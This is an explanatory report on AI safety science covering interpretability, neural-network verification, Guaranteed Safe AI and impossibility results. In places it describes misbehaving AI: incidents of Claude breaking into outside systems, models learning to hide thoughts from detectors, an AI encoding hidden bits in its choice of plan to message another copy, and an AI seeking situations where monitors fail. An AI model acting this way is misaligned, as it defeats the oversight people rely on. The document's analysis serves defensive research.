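Circuit tracing then shows how features affect one another. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei gives the example of asking a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, which together with "capital" activates Austin. Researchers call such a path a circuit. To find one, they calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and discard the connections that made little difference. They then test the circuit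 by changing its features. When Anthropic's researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

### How much have researchers explained?

The first results came from very small models. The blog post *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes how Anthropic's researchers split the activity of a model with 512 neurons into anywhere from about 2,000 to 100,000 features. No single number was correct, because a larger autoencoder divides a broad concept into several narrower ones.

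By 2024 the company had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, in which case the company had found at most 3 per cent of them. His estimate was a guess, and counting features is a poor way to measure progress if the total depends on how finely the autoencoder divides them.

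A better test is to replace a model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstructions of them and see how well the model still works. OpenAI did this in 2024 with GPT-4 and an autoencoder of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

Circuits were even harder to understand. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic's researchers said their tracing method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

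More recent tools also leave most of the activity unexplained. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic introduced in 2026, reads a changing set of words from a model's internal activity. These name concepts the model is using, including some that it never writes down. According to Anthropic, the lens accounts for less than a tenth of the activity inside Claude. In a comment on that work, Pranav Viswanath describes inserting concepts into the part of Llama-70B's activity that the lens does not cover. The model denied that anything was there, but the insertion made the matching word far more likely, and a different tool identified the concept nearly every time. An experiment described in a comment is weak evidence, but it suggests that activity the lens does not cover can affect what a model does.

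An explanation can also look convincing and be wrong. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Using the standard statistics of the time, they found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem with neural networks. Sparse autoencoders, and even experiments that intervene in a network, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose settings are random. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and stating how uncertain it is. Without such tests, Amodei's "MRI for AI" could produce similar false findings.

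### Are neurons easier to read than researchers thought?

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed too tangled to study directly. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this view was mostly mistaken. He had co-written some of the early papers that persuaded the field to give up on neurons.

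Cammarata retrained InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had contained almost no neurons that anyone could interpret. The new version had the same size and training data but used later design improvements, and Cammarata found that 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Neurons in smaller versions represented broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of one kind of car, and did not combine unrelated ones.

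The history of some neurons explains why they detect things that seem unrelated. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts the two directions, or poles, separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90 per cent of poles had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were unexplained. In 2023 a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The new percentages depend on what counts as one job and on whether weak activations matter. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis.

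Cammarata's colleagues then tested a related model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, more formally in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of its neuron activations to zero, its prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, another model could distinguish text that activates the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy. In a harder test, they switched a neuron off and substituted activations predicted from its description, which repaired 73 per cent of the damage that any substitute could repair.

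Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, reached a similar conclusion at Anthropic in November. They looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as at what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct responds to two unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but adds the name John for both. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally stood for concepts related to the fact.

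If these findings hold for the largest models, researchers can skip the difficult step of building an imperfect copy of the network before studying it. They would still have a very large number of neurons to understand. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token to keep their prediction error from rising by more than 2.9 per cent.

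| Model family | Sizes compared (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but the number of neurons needed still rises. In the largest Gemma model, a single token needs 286,000 neurons, and reading a description of each one would take more than three days at one per second without a break.

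Neurons are also only part of the network. Layers communicate through the residual stream, a shared running total that each layer reads from and adds to. *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons* (Linsefors, 2026) agrees that the neurons are probably free of superposition but expects it in the residual stream, where the need to compress information is much greater. Shone and Dunlap found that what a neuron writes to the stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which helps somewhat with this problem.

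testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises a more basic objection. Researchers wanted to understand networks partly in order to anticipate bad behaviour in unexpected situations, so it matters a great deal which texts they use to test their explanations. A description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary web pages might fail on the one unusual request that matters.

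The small unexplained share also amounts to a large number of poles. Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons and so about 3.3 million poles. Two to four per cent of those is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles, which leaves plenty of room for a hidden goal.

Neurons are already useful for less demanding work. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used them to detect harmful text, though usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Amodei describes a similar exercise in which one team planted a flaw in a model and several others found it, some using interpretability tools. These are good tests of whether a tool can find something, but they are less informative about how often it would miss a hidden goal that nobody had planted, which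 is the error rate a safety plan would need.

### Is complete understanding possible?

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind no longer aims to reverse-engineer neural networks completely. In a 2025 essay, Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI. Every current method leaves errors, and researchers cannot tell whether what they have missed is important. Failing to find deception is therefore weak evidence that there is none. Nanda still values interpretability as one safeguard among several, because it may catch problems that tests of behaviour miss.

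Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defends the goal of complete understanding in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Gao compares partial methods to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, when a debugger would show at once that several of the programmer's assumptions were wrong. AGI will probably look very different from current models, and developers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to stop working.

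Gao argues that strict tests can measure progress towards the ambitious goal, which critics often call too vague for that. Researchers can replace a feature's activations with ones predicted from its written explanation, or disable everything outside a proposed circuit, and see whether the model still performs. When Gao wrote, every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest versions of these tests, so researchers used weaker ones and tried to work up. Gao takes this to mean that the field has a clear direction and a long way to go. It also means that no method had achieved even partial success by the standard a safety plan would want.

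Gao's best evidence is that circuits have become much simpler. In 2022, researchers studied how a small model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The circuit they found had more than two dozen components called attention heads, each with 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500 channels. It still left out a large part of the network. Gao and colleagues now train models in which most connections are fixed at zero, so each neuron interacts with only a few others. In those models, they can explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. A person can often understand one of these circuits fully in a day.

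Gao admits that the comparison is not quite fair, because the new circuits come from models built to be easy to interpret. Neurons chosen at random from those models are much less clear than those in the published circuits, and the method can't be scaled up directly to the most powerful AI. Gao's next goal is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018, in the hope that it would show researchers how to do the same for GPT-2. Even tiny networks can be hard to interpret. In January 2026, the post *AlgZoo* presented a collection of models with fewer than 1,500 parameters as still uninterpreted.

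A reader of Gao's essay objected that complete understanding is unattainable in principle, because an AI learns more of the world's detail than a human mind can hold. Gao could reply that a person only needs to be able to answer any particular question, given enough time. But to be certain of one answer, the person has to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the network would change it, which again requires understanding everything.

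The same reader had once hoped that good approximate arguments would be enough, but became less optimistic because of how networks behave in practice. When researchers disable one component, others sometimes compensate, so an important component can look unimportant. Some components also push against the answer that the rest of the network supports.

Another reader defended the ambitious goal on different grounds. Training a model until a detector of bad thoughts stops going off may teach the model to hide those thoughts from the detector. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade, and it would let developers correct the cause of a problem. This is a good reason to keep some people working on the ambitious version, but the first reader's objection was that nobody can achieve complete understanding, however valuable it would be.

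The objection is strongest against one person understanding a whole network. Thousands of people or machines could each understand a part, as engineers do with an airliner, but they would still have to show that the parts interact only in the ways they had described. Airliner engineers can show this because they designed the parts to be separate, whereas nobody designed the parts of a trained network. Gao's sparse models are an attempt to build in some of that separation, which makes them more promising for this purpose than explaining an existing model after training.

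An intermediate approach is to train AI assistants to interpret other models. Researchers give the assistant a task that requires knowledge of another model's internal workings, such as predicting that model's behaviour from its activations. One part of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and a second part answers questions using only that list. People can then read the list to see what an answer was based on.

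This approach would improve with more data and computing power, without people having to study each neuron. People could check many of the answers by experiment. But the assistant is itself a trained network, and a short list may omit whatever does not help with the training task. If a hidden goal never affected behaviour during training, learning about it would not help the assistant with that task. The method could therefore explain ordinary behaviour much better without making hidden goals any easier to rule out.

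### Interpretability's race with AI

In April 2025 Amodei described "a race between interpretability and model intelligence". He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years (between 2030 and 2035). But he thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He suggested several ways to narrow the gap, including more research and export controls on chips. He also said Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, at least three years earlier than he had forecast for a reliable diagnostic.

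His dates for powerful AI still look plausible. As of October 2026, Anthropic's safety roadmap (2026) gives early 2027 as the earliest plausible date for AI that could fully automate, or dramatically speed up, the work of large, top-tier research teams.

If Hassabis is right to expect AGI in two to three years, the diagnostic has about a 40 per cent chance of coming first if it arrives in April 2030, and about a 10 per cent chance if it arrives in April 2035. With Erdil's median date of 2040, the chances are about 85 and 66 per cent. These odds use the same constant yearly rate as before and don't include deployment lag. They are much better than the odds for implants or emulation, but a reliable diagnostic is less than complete understanding, and it could detect most problems and still miss a crucial one.

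Anthropic does not appear to have announced whether it has met the 2027 target or dropped it. The October roadmap does not mention it. In February 2026, the company set a more modest goal of using interpretability in its checks on new models in a way that added "meaningful signal beyond behavioral methods alone". Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) gives the deadline as 1 October 2026 and says the company had moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the goal and high confidence in the rest. On 19 October, the company retired the goal to reconsider which alignment goals work best, and reported that all its recent system cards, the documents that accompany new models, included evidence from interpretability.

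In December the company's interpretability team described a larger change in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). For years the team had mainly pursued a complete understanding of neural networks, but it now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers can rely less on reading that reasoning. The team also has to investigate real incidents, including ones in which Claude broke into outside computer systems, and work out why the model acted as it did.

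The change may help Anthropic meet its 2027 target, since a tool can detect most problems without explaining the whole network. But it also makes complete understanding less likely in time, because Anthropic and Google DeepMind have now both moved their interpretability teams to nearer-term goals.

Meanwhile, developers release models on weaker evidence than complete understanding would provide. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that the company's models are "very unlikely" to have severe and pervasive misalignment that the company has failed to notice. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misaligned models, an analysis of how the company trained its current models, and an alignment assessment. Interpretability contributes to the alignment assessment, but none of the four requires complete understanding.

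Even the partial methods take time to apply to each new model. When Anthropic set its goal for 2026, it warned that using interpretability on a new frontier model might take more time than is available before release.

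## Can an AI system be proved safe?

A mathematical proof can rule out a failure even if nobody understands the whole network. People who talk about provably safe AI may have either of two aims. One is to prove something about the network itself, for example that no input in a certain range can make it give a forbidden answer. The other is to treat the network as a black box and let it take an action only when there is a proof that the action is safe. Researchers already do the first, but only for fairly small networks. The second could work for a network of any size, but it requires a mathematical description of the part of the world in which the AI acts.

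### A proof about a tiny network

Many neural networks rely on a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative numbers into zero. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and calculates a single output:

*y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂)*

The developers want to prove that y is never negative. They could try a million pairs of inputs without finding a negative output, but there would always be pairs they hadn't tried.

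The quickest method is to work out the range of each part. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between 0 and 2, and so does its ReLU. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 1. The output y therefore lies between 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. These bounds are correct but don't prove that y is at least 0. The lower bound of −1 combines the smallest value of the first part with the largest value of the second, and no pair of inputs produces both.

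Better verifiers keep track of how each part depends on the inputs. For any z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never more than (z + 1)/2. Using that limit for the second part gives:

*y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 = x₁/2 + 3x₂/2 − 1/2*

The output therefore can't be below −0.5, which is closer but still not a proof.

The rest of the proof splits all possible inputs into two cases. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the second ReLU equals x₁ − x₂, and the output simplifies to 2x₂, which is never negative. If x₁ is smaller than x₂, the second ReLU is 0 and the output is x₁ + x₂, which is also never negative.

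Each ReLU that could be either on or off doubles the number of cases. Ten of them give 1,024 cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Practical verifiers avoid checking most of these cases by splitting on one neuron at a time, calculating limits for each half, and splitting again only where the limits don't settle the question. This often works very well, but it probably can't be fast on every network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester has shown how to turn 3-SAT, a standard type of logic puzzle, into a small ReLU network. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore also solve every such puzzle quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

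### What verifiers can prove today

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The verifier proved the property in 1,982 of the settled tasks and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

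A success rate of 94 per cent sounds as if the problem is nearly solved, but the competing teams vote on which sets of tasks count in the main track, and many of the tasks are easy. A deliberately simple verifier, entered as a baseline, settled 1,551 of them. The networks are also small, and the properties are modest:

| Network | Parameters | What the verifier has to prove |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | Small changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values don't change the label |
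| Image generators | 500,000 to 68 million | The picture shows a vehicle at about the requested distance |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Small changes to a picture don't change the label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The network's turning advice obeys ten rules |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every rewording of a sentence gets the right label |
| Drone controller | 275 | The drone stays stable |

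VGG16 is large for the field, but Qwen3-32B, the open language model in Cammarata's study of neurons, has more than 200 times as many parameters. Each VGG16 task also covers only pictures that are nearly identical to one starting picture. Such a proof doesn't show that the label is right, or that the network would recognise the same object from another angle.

The vision transformers are closest in design to the models behind chatbots. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the researchers who supplied them shrank them greatly, to two or three layers, because full transformers are so hard to verify. The sentence classifiers are closest in subject, and one of them recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is human. A language model turns the sentence into a list of numbers and a small network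 classifies the list, but the proof covers only the small network.

Verification has made progress on small networks. When researchers first checked the aircraft networks, which have 300 neurons each, some tasks took days and others never finished. Competition organisers now allow 116 seconds per task. But the largest network in the 2025 competition was still VGG16, and its tasks date from 2022. The organisers have suggested using tasks designed to track progress from year to year but haven't yet introduced any, so forecasters have no trend to extrapolate.

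Even networks that researchers train specially for verification can still be hard to verify. Ladner and colleagues describe six such image classifiers. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per task, the verification program α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 tasks, including 14 per cent of the tasks for one classifier. The special training also makes a network less accurate. One classifier labelled 84 per cent of pictures correctly after being trained to withstand tiny changes to them, but the same design labelled 57 per cent correctly when trained to withstand changes four times as large.

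Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample. Rounding causes some problems. Most verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them at every step, and Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that worked on one machine and failed on another. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a popular software-testing library, argued that ignoring rounding makes the conclusions irrelevant. That criticism does not apply to every verifier, since the French tool PyRAT can allow for rounding on ordinary processors.

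His objection about size is harder to answer. He thinks even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. The competition results support him, although the team behind NeuralSAT, another verifier, has begun to extend its methods to large GPT models. A shortage of programmers is probably not the main obstacle. Two researchers at Stony Brook University had Anthropic's Claude write a new verifier in two months, and the verifier came second in the 2026 competition, settling 3,108 tasks.

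Even a verifier that could handle the largest models would need a mathematical statement of the property to prove. Developers can write "the label doesn't change" as a few inequalities between the network's outputs, but they can't write "this advice won't hurt anyone" that way. Harm depends on what happens after someone follows the advice, and a proof about the network alone covers only its inputs and outputs.

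### Shorter proofs from understanding

Methods based on limits and splits ignore what a network has learned. Researchers who know how it works might be able to prove more with less calculation. Suppose a network has learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 1 and 64. The obvious way to prove how often it is right is to run it on all of the roughly 17 million possible lists. If researchers know that it finds the largest number by giving it more weight than the others, they might only have to check that each number outweighs every smaller one. In the ideal case, that means checking about 2,000 pairs.

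Gross and colleagues tried this approach on a similar task in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). They proved lower bounds on the accuracy of single-layer transformers. The better they understood a model, the shorter they could make the proof. A more faithful explanation also gave a tighter bound, so the method can grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes a model and a proposed explanation and returns a worst-case figure for the model's accuracy. A convincing but wrong explanation, like those that interpretability tools can produce for untrained networks, would score badly.

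The main obstacle was that small errors accumulated. An explanation leaves a little unexplained noise in each part of the network, and a proof has to allow for all of it pushing the answer in the wrong direction at once. If 1,000 parts can each shift the answer by 0.01, the worst case is a shift of 10, although random shifts would usually add up to only about 0.3. Gross and colleagues suggest that researchers might settle for estimates of the typical case. Those would help measure accuracy but wouldn't help rule out a rare disaster. Even the full proofs can't rule one out, because they concern only average accuracy.

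### One action under Guaranteed Safe AI

Guaranteed Safe AI, a design by Dalrymple and colleagues, places a world model, a safety specification and a verifier between the AI and the world, so the AI can only propose actions. One of their examples is a self-driving car. A single lane change, with invented numbers, shows how the parts work together.

The AI is driving at 25 metres per second and proposes to move into the next lane, where another car is 40 metres behind and travelling at 30 metres per second. The safety specification requires a gap of at least 10 metres throughout the lane change, which takes three seconds. The world model's only assumption about the other driver is that they will not accelerate by more than 2 metres per second squared. The sensors may be wrong by up to 2 metres, so the verifier starts with a gap of 38 metres.

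In three seconds the other car gains 15 metres from its higher speed and at most another 9 metres from accelerating, so the gap can't fall below 38 − 24 = 14 metres. That meets the specification, so the verifier issues a proof and the car changes lanes. If the measured gap had been 30 metres, the worst case would have left only 6 metres, so the verifier would not have issued a proof and the car would have stayed in its lane.

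The other driver might accelerate at 4 metres per second squared. The gap could then shrink to 5 metres even though the proof contained no mistake, because one of its assumptions was false. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore add a monitor that checks the assumptions while the system is running, and a simpler backup controller that can take over if one fails.

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by their co-author Nora Ammann, describes a version that relies more on the backup. Before each step, the verifier has to prove only that the backup could still bring the system to safety a step or two later, not that the AI's whole plan is safe.

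The design has two advantages over proofs about networks. The AI can be any size, because the verifier examines the proposed action, not the network. The AI can also supply the proof itself, since finding a proof is hard but checking one is easy. A proof checker needs only a few hundred lines of code, so people can read all of it. They don't have to trust the AI, but they do have to trust the world model, the specification and the measurements, which critics have focused on.

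### Is the world model good enough?

Andrew Dickson, one of the critics Ammann answers, argues that any proof will apply only to a simplified and uncertain picture of the world. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that the design moves the problem without solving it, because someone still has to show that the world model is accurate. He would prefer researchers to spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

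Ammann replies that a world model has to be accurate but doesn't have to be exact. A model that puts a temperature below 50 degrees can be right without giving the exact temperature. Similarly, the lane-change proof holds whether the other driver brakes, keeps going or accelerates gently. She adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that writing them down at least lets other people check them.

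This reply works for machines whose behaviour has known limits, such as a car's maximum acceleration or the most current a power line can carry. When nobody knows the limits, designers may set them too narrowly, and real events will sometimes fall outside them. If designers instead allow for almost anything, the verifier will rarely find a proof and the AI will rarely be allowed to act. For example, a car that had to allow for every conceivable manoeuvre by other drivers might never leave its lane.

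Dalrymple and colleagues also give a formula for small errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system with a proof of safety over *n* steps will be safe in the real world with probability at least:

*(1 − ε)ⁿ*

With an error rate of one in a million, a single decision is 99.9999 per cent safe, but the guaranteed chance that a million decisions are all safe is only 37 per cent. A car that makes one decision every three seconds would make a million in about 35 days of continuous driving. The true chance of harm may be much lower than the remaining 63 per cent, because not every error causes an accident, but the proof does not establish that.

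A monitor and a backup improve these numbers greatly. If they fail to catch one error in 10,000, the guarantee after a million decisions is 99.99 per cent. This assumes that the backup is no more likely to fail when the model is wrong. That may hold for ordinary faults, but an AI deliberately trying to escape its limits would look for situations in which both fail.

Dalrymple and colleagues offer a more general defence. They argue that an AI can threaten humanity only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if the world is predictable enough for that, it should also be possible to model it well enough for safety. This argument has two weaknesses. An attacker needs only one plan that works, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's own understanding of the world might also be far too complicated for people to check.

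### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues admit that it is hard to specify harm for a chatbot. Whether advice harms someone can depend on countless facts about that person. Developers could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but they would then have to read its beliefs, which again requires interpretability. A measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints, might work until a capable system began optimizing for it.

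Proponents of safety proofs suggest using specifications that are narrower than a definition of harm and stricter than necessary. For example, requiring cars to stay 10 metres apart prevents them from colliding. A specification for the whole system can also be easier to write than one for its parts. "The car doesn't hit anyone" is fairly easy to express in terms of positions and speeds, whereas nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian. The proof then needs an assumption about how often the camera system misses a pedestrian, and that figure has to come from testing.

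Machines that make DNA to order could help someone produce a dangerous virus, so Tegmark and Omohundro proposed requiring a proof that each sequence the machines make is safe for people. Hatfield-Dodds said this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", since scientists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does.

Ammann suggests a narrower test. To infect someone, a virus needs a protein that gets it into human cells. A verifier could compare every protein that a genetic sequence codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and approve the sequence only if no pair would let a virus in. The test wouldn't require simulating the whole body, but it would reject some useful gene therapies and miss other dangers, such as a sequence that codes for a poison. Ammann accepts that the test is beyond present abilities.

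Dalrymple and colleagues include a more modest goal among those achievable soon, which is a machine that provably cannot make certain known pathogens. The machine would compare each order with a list instead of judging whether it is harmful. It would block an order for smallpox but not one for a new virus that isn't on the list. Narrow specifications therefore answer the objection where harm can happen only through a few measurable quantities, such as the distance between two cars, but not for systems that mainly talk to people.

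### Does the proof match the machine?

Dickson's example of a partial guarantee is the Perseverance lander, which put a rover on Mars. Engineers had verified that its software would run as designed, but nobody had proved that the landing would succeed or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. He also argues that a proof about the physical world requires detailed measurements of its starting state, which are often impossible to get.

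For many machines, Ammann's reply about exactness also applies to the measurements. The lane-change proof, for example, needed the distance to the other car only to within 2 metres. Such ranges help much less with living things. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that even perfect knowledge of physics wouldn't reveal whether a molecule is toxic, because toxicity depends on details of human cells that scientists have to discover by observation.

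The actual machine may also differ from the one described in the proof, because the manufacturer made a mistake or someone added a hidden way in. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to a particular device, together with hardware that shows whether anyone has tampered with it. This could work for new equipment that a trusted manufacturer builds for the purpose, but it doesn't help much with the huge number of chips and machines already in use, which have no such protection.

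### Proof against an attacker

Dickson would find the programme more reasonable if it aimed only for rough estimates of failure rates, which engineers already use. Dalrymple, Omohundro and their colleagues reply that estimates from testing are not enough when somebody is trying to cause a failure. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding weaknesses, and may itself be an AI. Ammann adds that a verifier can also prove an upper limit on a probability, so the choice is not only between certainty and rough estimates. The verifier might prove, for example, that a component has at most a 1 per cent chance of getting hotter than 15 degrees.

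These two replies are hard to combine. A limit of 1 per cent is useful if the outcome depends on the weather, but an attacker will look for the 1 per cent, so the limit has to hold for every move the attacker could make, not just on average. The lane-change proof has the right form because it covers every acceleration up to a maximum. It would hold against a hostile driver in an ordinary car, but not against one who had a faster car or blinded the sensors.

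The argument for requiring proof is good where designers can list everything an attacker could do. They often can for software, because an attacker on the internet can only send it data. Ammann points to seL4, a verified operating system kernel, and to a US military research programme that showed engineers could eliminate all exploitable bugs from some software. But attackers have broken into verified systems through physical weaknesses in their chips. Tegmark and Omohundro want to verify the hardware too, from the processors to sensors that erase their secret keys if anyone tampers with them.

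The AI behind the verifier might be an attacker too. If 1,024 different plans all pass the safety check, its choice among them can carry ten bits of hidden information, perhaps a message to another copy of itself. Ammann's solution is to demand a second proof that the plan is the only correct answer. The AI can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Where a unique answer is impractical, the designers could limit the number of choices. Requiring a unique answer is a good defence for tasks such as finding the cheapest delivery schedule under fixed rules, but there is no single correct way to write a research report.

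### Does mathematics rule it out?

Some critics argue that it is impossible in principle to prove advanced AI safe. They start from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Rice proved that for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no method can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has the property.

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) give a related argument in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. It concerns an AI, A, that judges whether programs will eventually stop. Someone writes a program that asks A whether that same program will stop. The program runs forever if A answers that it will stop, and stops at once if A gives any other answer. If A never makes a false claim, it can't answer that the program will stop, so the program does stop. Anyone who trusts A never to make a false claim can prove this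 in a few lines, but A can never state it.

Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no AI can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, but their definitions are very strict. "Safe" means never making a false claim, and "AGI" means being able to solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. A system that declined to answer one artificial puzzle would fail their test for AGI, but would do no harm and could still be extremely capable. They acknowledge that looser definitions could be good enough in practice.

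In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) focuses more on AI that rewrites itself. He proves that no general method can determine whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Having another AGI supervise it doesn't help, because the supervisor would need checking too. He accepts that one fixed, finite system can be checked in principle, although the check might take impossibly long. He also accepts that a narrow system that has stopped changing can be certified.

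Melo and colleagues argued in 2025 that developers could avoid the problem by building only finite systems that are certain to halt. Gumbau Mezquita answers that such a guarantee covers one version of the system, not whatever it turns into.

However, developers don't need a method that works for every program. They can run only programs that come with a proof and refuse all others, including each new version of an AI that wants to change itself. Engineers could verify seL4 despite Rice's theorem because they wrote it with the proof in mind. The verifier will refuse some safe programs because nobody can find a proof for them. Gumbau Mezquita reaches a similar view through a different argument, treating the requirement that programs carry proofs as a real form of containment that makes the system less general. The impossibility results therefore rule out a universal safety test, but developers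 may still be able to verify systems they design for that purpose from the start.

### How much of the danger would this cover?

Ammann says Guaranteed Safe AI suits areas that scientists understand well and where small disturbances don't make outcomes unpredictable, such as power grids and supply chains. She doesn't recommend it for chatbots, or for anything that depends heavily on particular individuals' decisions. The approach is a way to get useful work out of an AI that may be too dangerous to deal with directly, provided the AI isn't advanced enough to discover and exploit new physics. It doesn't try to give the AI good goals.

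Hatfield-Dodds doubts that people would accept such limits. He supports using AI to write verified software, but doesn't expect that software to match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Some work would still go to unverified systems, and their risks would remain. He also argues that AI wouldn't remain a tool that only answers questions, because a user can ask it for the best next action, carry out the answer automatically and ask again.

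Ammann's best response is that narrow uses can still reduce the wider danger. If verified software protected power stations, water supplies and laboratories, a hostile AI would have fewer ways to do damage, whoever had built it. Costs could also fall over time. Dalrymple and colleagues expect developers to reuse the same world models and specifications for each new AI, whereas safety tests have to be repeated every time. These arguments make a strong case for verifying critical infrastructure, and AI that can write proofs may make the work much cheaper.

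Safety proofs are a weaker answer to the danger from an AI that does the work of a whole research laboratory. A verifier could check some of its results, such as mathematical proofs and programs with precise requirements. But much of its work would be advice, plans and experimental designs for people to act on, and nobody knows how to write a safety specification for those. A company that let its AI do only what the company could prove safe would have to give up most of that work, while its competitors could carry on without the restriction.

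## Will AI itself bring the missing science sooner?

Forecasts put human brain emulation in the late 2040s, and implants that record a thousand times as many neurons at about the same time or later. These forecasts mostly assume that research will continue at the pace people have managed so far. If AI can do much of a scientist's work, the dates may be decades too late. This argument has become harder to dismiss since OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem, decades earlier than AI researchers had expected. A safety science could also mature much earlier than forecast, but only if AI can speed up nearly all of its work.

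### The limit on a partial speed-up

Suppose AI does a share *p* of a project *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. (Here *s* is a speed-up, not the yearly rate in the timing formula.) The whole project then goes faster by:

*Speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)*

Speeding up one part of a project can only save the time that part takes, a limit computer engineers call Amdahl's law. A ten-year project might consist of six years of desk work and four years of growing cells, operating on animals and waiting for results. If AI does the desk work ten times faster, that part takes about seven months, but the whole project still takes 4.6 years. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would take four years, so it can never go more than 2.5 times faster. If only 10 per cent of the work is physical, the limit is ten times faster.

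| Share of the work that can't be hurried (illustrative) | Rest goes 2 times faster | Rest goes 10 times faster | Rest goes 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 1% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

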